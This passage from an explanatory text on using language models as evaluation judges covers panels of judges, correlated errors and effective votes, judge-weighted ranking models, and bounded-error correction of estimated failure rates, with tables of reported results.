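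Verga and colleagues combined three cheap models into a panel of judges and compared it with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. The first three columns show kappa with human raters on question-answering datasets, where the judges also saw a reference answer. The last column shows tau between each judge's ranking of systems and Chatbot Arena's.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Tau |
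|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Command R | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. The gap between its scores and people's scores also varied less across systems, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the judge whose gap varied most.

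GPT-4 was a weak baseline here, partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel's lead over its best member was also small. With the nine systems the paper names, the difference between a tau of 0.73 and one of 0.78 amounts to ranking about one more pair of systems in the right order. The stronger argument for the panel is that it did well on every task, so a developer did not need to know in advance which judge was best.

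### How many independent votes a panel contains

Combining judges helps because their errors partly cancel out, but errors that they share do not. Suppose n judges have equally variable errors, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single judge. A smaller number of fully independent judges would reach the same variance:

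effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every vote counts in full, and if ρ is 1, the whole panel counts as one vote. Three judges with a correlation of 0.4 count as 1.7 votes. Adding judges brings the effective number of votes closer to 1/ρ but never above it, so with a correlation of 0.4, even a hundred judges count as fewer than 2.5 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets that test inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench.

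On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. On the other tests, they were equivalent to between 1.99 and 2.48 votes. The last column of the table shows the panel's simulated accuracy if the same judges had made their errors independently.

| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
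|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair, because finding that judge requires the correct labels. A developer without labels might pick any of the nine judges, and their average accuracy on MNLI was only 67.5%. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, 4.5 points higher than that average.

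Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable answers. A third of the items in each inference dataset were those on which people disagreed most, and several judges might choose the same defensible minority answer. Such answers cannot explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

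Unanimous votes were also wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%.

### More votes, more judges and stronger judges

The simplest panel is one judge that votes several times, and it improves accuracy the least. Yang, Hou and Yang had Qwen3 1.7B judge the LLMBar pairs repeatedly with random sampling. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a gain of about eight pairs out of 419. The errors in repeated votes by Qwen3 judges were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide only as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

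They also checked whether correlation between the votes explains such small gains. Predictions of these panels' accuracy on LLMBar were off by a median of 7.8 points when the votes were treated as independent, compared with 0.8 points when the measured correlation was included.

Larger panels soon stop improving too. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated Kohli's test with 32 judges and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also found that the share of judges choosing each label matched the share of people choosing it about as closely as a random sample of two to four people would. On a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, another 32 judges did only about as well as one or two people.

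Picking judges that make different mistakes helps slightly. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members with judges ranked 15th or lower. The best swaps made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But they chose those swaps using the correct labels for the same items they measured accuracy on, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

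Even a different kind of model can make the same mistakes as language-model judges. In *SLMJury*, Laddha and colleagues tried ten three-judge panels made up of ordinary language models, and the best panel was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares such judges with the decision model Jev. On 82 of 83 items that Jev got wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of those 82 items may be mislabeled, but adding Jev to the panel would not have helped on the rest.

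A panel of weak judges also does not necessarily match a strong one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often verdicts changed when two answers swapped places. It used easy pairs, whose answers came from models of very different ability, and hard pairs, whose answers came from a single model.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
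| Best judge in the strong panel (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Strong panel | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best judge in the weak panel (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weak panel | 11.6% | 40.0% |

Each panel was slightly more consistent than its best member, but the weak panel was still far less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. These figures do not measure accuracy.

Judges that debated before deciding did worse than judges that voted. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a debate among several copies of Qwen3-4B raised the share of inconsistent verdicts on easy pairs from 12.9% to 33.4%. Laddha and colleagues found a smaller loss when judges marked solutions as right or wrong. Their best debate reached 87.0%, while the same judge alone reached 87.8%.

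Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that one faulty judge can bias a panel's average score without limit, and they propose a more robust way to combine scores. A scale from 1 to 10 limits this bias, but it can still change a ranking. If two judges give a system 8 and a third gives it 1 because that judge refuses to grade the topic, the average is 5.7 while the median is 8. The median protects a ranking only if most of the judges are sound.

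### Estimating reliability from the verdicts alone

A simple vote gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to correct this. Each judge gets a sensitivity, γ, and the chance that it prefers system X, with strength x, to system Y, with strength y, is

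P(judge prefers X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(x − y)))

If X's strength exceeds Y's by 1, a judge with a sensitivity γ of 2 prefers X 88% of the time. A judge with a γ of 0.5 prefers X 62% of the time, and one with a γ of 0 does so 50% of the time. The method estimates the strengths and sensitivities together by finding the values that make all the verdicts most likely. It gives more weight to judges that follow the common order more consistently, and it needs no human labels.

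In a test on Chatbot Arena data with ten judges and 20 systems, the weighted model's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 for the ordinary model. Three swaps of neighbouring systems would produce a correlation of 0.9955. The weighted model put GPT-4 first, as people did, but its estimate of GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, far less than the margin of error. The ordinary model put GPT-4 third. On a separate set of 45 systems and 18 judges, weighting made the confidence intervals 13.5% narrower on average.

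The model assumes that a judge is equally sensitive on every kind of question and that judges err independently once their sensitivities are known. Kohli's results contradict the second assumption. γ measures how sharply a judge follows the order the model infers from all the judges, and Xu and colleagues warn that it does not measure correctness.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a third component, a judge's systematic preference for certain systems. In their example, answer A to a programming task is correct but terse, while answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. A programming expert prefers A, but two general judges prefer B. In their pooled verdicts, A wins only 31% of its comparisons with B, and collecting more verdicts makes that wrong result look more certain.

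Their model also puts B first in its consensus ranking, because most of the judges do. Its advantage is that it reports the expert's different order separately, but the developer still has to know which judge is the expert.

On real data, the added component improved predictions of held-out verdicts from 58% to 65% on Chatbot Arena and from 70% to 76% on MT-Bench. These figures measure how well the model describes its judges, and it could predict their verdicts very well even if those verdicts were biased.

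A harder test added a source that always favoured one group of systems and supplied about as many verdicts as all the original judges together. The correlation between the new ranking and the original one fell to 0.62 on one dataset, 0.23 on MT-Bench, 0.17 on Chatbot Arena and −0.33 on the fourth dataset. The simpler models mostly did worse, but Yu and colleagues accept that coordinated bias can shift their consensus too.

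### Why shared errors need outside labels

As with the bonus for elaborate wording described earlier, verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish a bias from real quality. Adding judges with the same bias does not help, and can even hide the bias. If nine judges favour long answers and a tenth ignores length, the tenth will disagree with the rest, and a model that weights judges by consensus will give less weight to the only unbiased judge.

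Kohli's more sophisticated ways of combining the nine judges had the same problem. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them, lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Even weighting judges by their accuracy against the correct labels hardly changed any result, because a weight for each judge cannot correct an item on which nearly all of them are wrong.

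Labels are more useful for checking the panel's verdicts, including the unanimous ones. In the comparison with Arena's voters described earlier, people agreed with only about three in five unanimous verdicts. If 9.1% of a panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 100 of them will contain about nine errors. A developer who is ranking systems also needs to check whether those errors favour particular systems.

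### Putting bounds on a judge's errors

Human labels can also correct a judge's total score. Prediction-powered inference does this without assuming anything about how the judge errs. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead model two error rates explicitly, to get more from a small number of labels. Their goal is to estimate how often one system fails, for example by giving an unsafe answer. The judge flags some answers as failures, and rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's score gives

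failure rate = (share flagged − a) / (c − a)

where c is the share of real failures that the judge catches and a is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags.

Suppose the judge flags 20% of answers, c is 80% and a is 10%. The failure rate is then (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 14%. If a is really 5%, the failure rate is 20%. A small error in the false-alarm rate, a, can therefore change the result a lot, and a few dozen human labels are too few to measure that rate precisely.

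The method, called constrained maximum likelihood, uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate. If people find 20 failures and the judge caught 16 of them, the range for c is roughly 67% to 87%. The method then searches for the failure rate that best fits both the human labels and the much larger set of verdicts, while keeping c and a within their ranges.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this approach reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Grouping the answers by how confident the judge was, and setting separate ranges for each group, reduced it by up to about 30%. An unbiased method would need roughly 10% more human labels to match the first gain and 43% more to match the second. The improvement was largest when labels were scarce.

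In return, the method accepts some bias. Shen and colleagues use ranges that should contain the true value only about 75% of the time. They prove that fixing an error rate at a wrong value leaves a bias that more data does not remove. When failures are rare, a wrong false-alarm rate causes the most bias. The method also assumes that the labelled answers are representative and that people label them correctly, so it cannot correct mistakes that people share with the judge.

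Shen and colleagues estimated failure rates for single systems and did not test rankings. Ranking systems would require labels for each one, because a judge's error rates can differ between systems. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that error rates measured on one agent cannot in general be applied to another.

Correcting scores with error rates measured on only one system can leave the ranking wrong. In the earlier example, systems A and B had true scores of 0.80 and 0.84, but the judge gave them 0.820 and 0.813. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 0.80 for A and 0.79 for B, so B still ranks second even though it is better. When the available labels do not cover a system, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends reporting the set of ranks that system could have instead of a single order.
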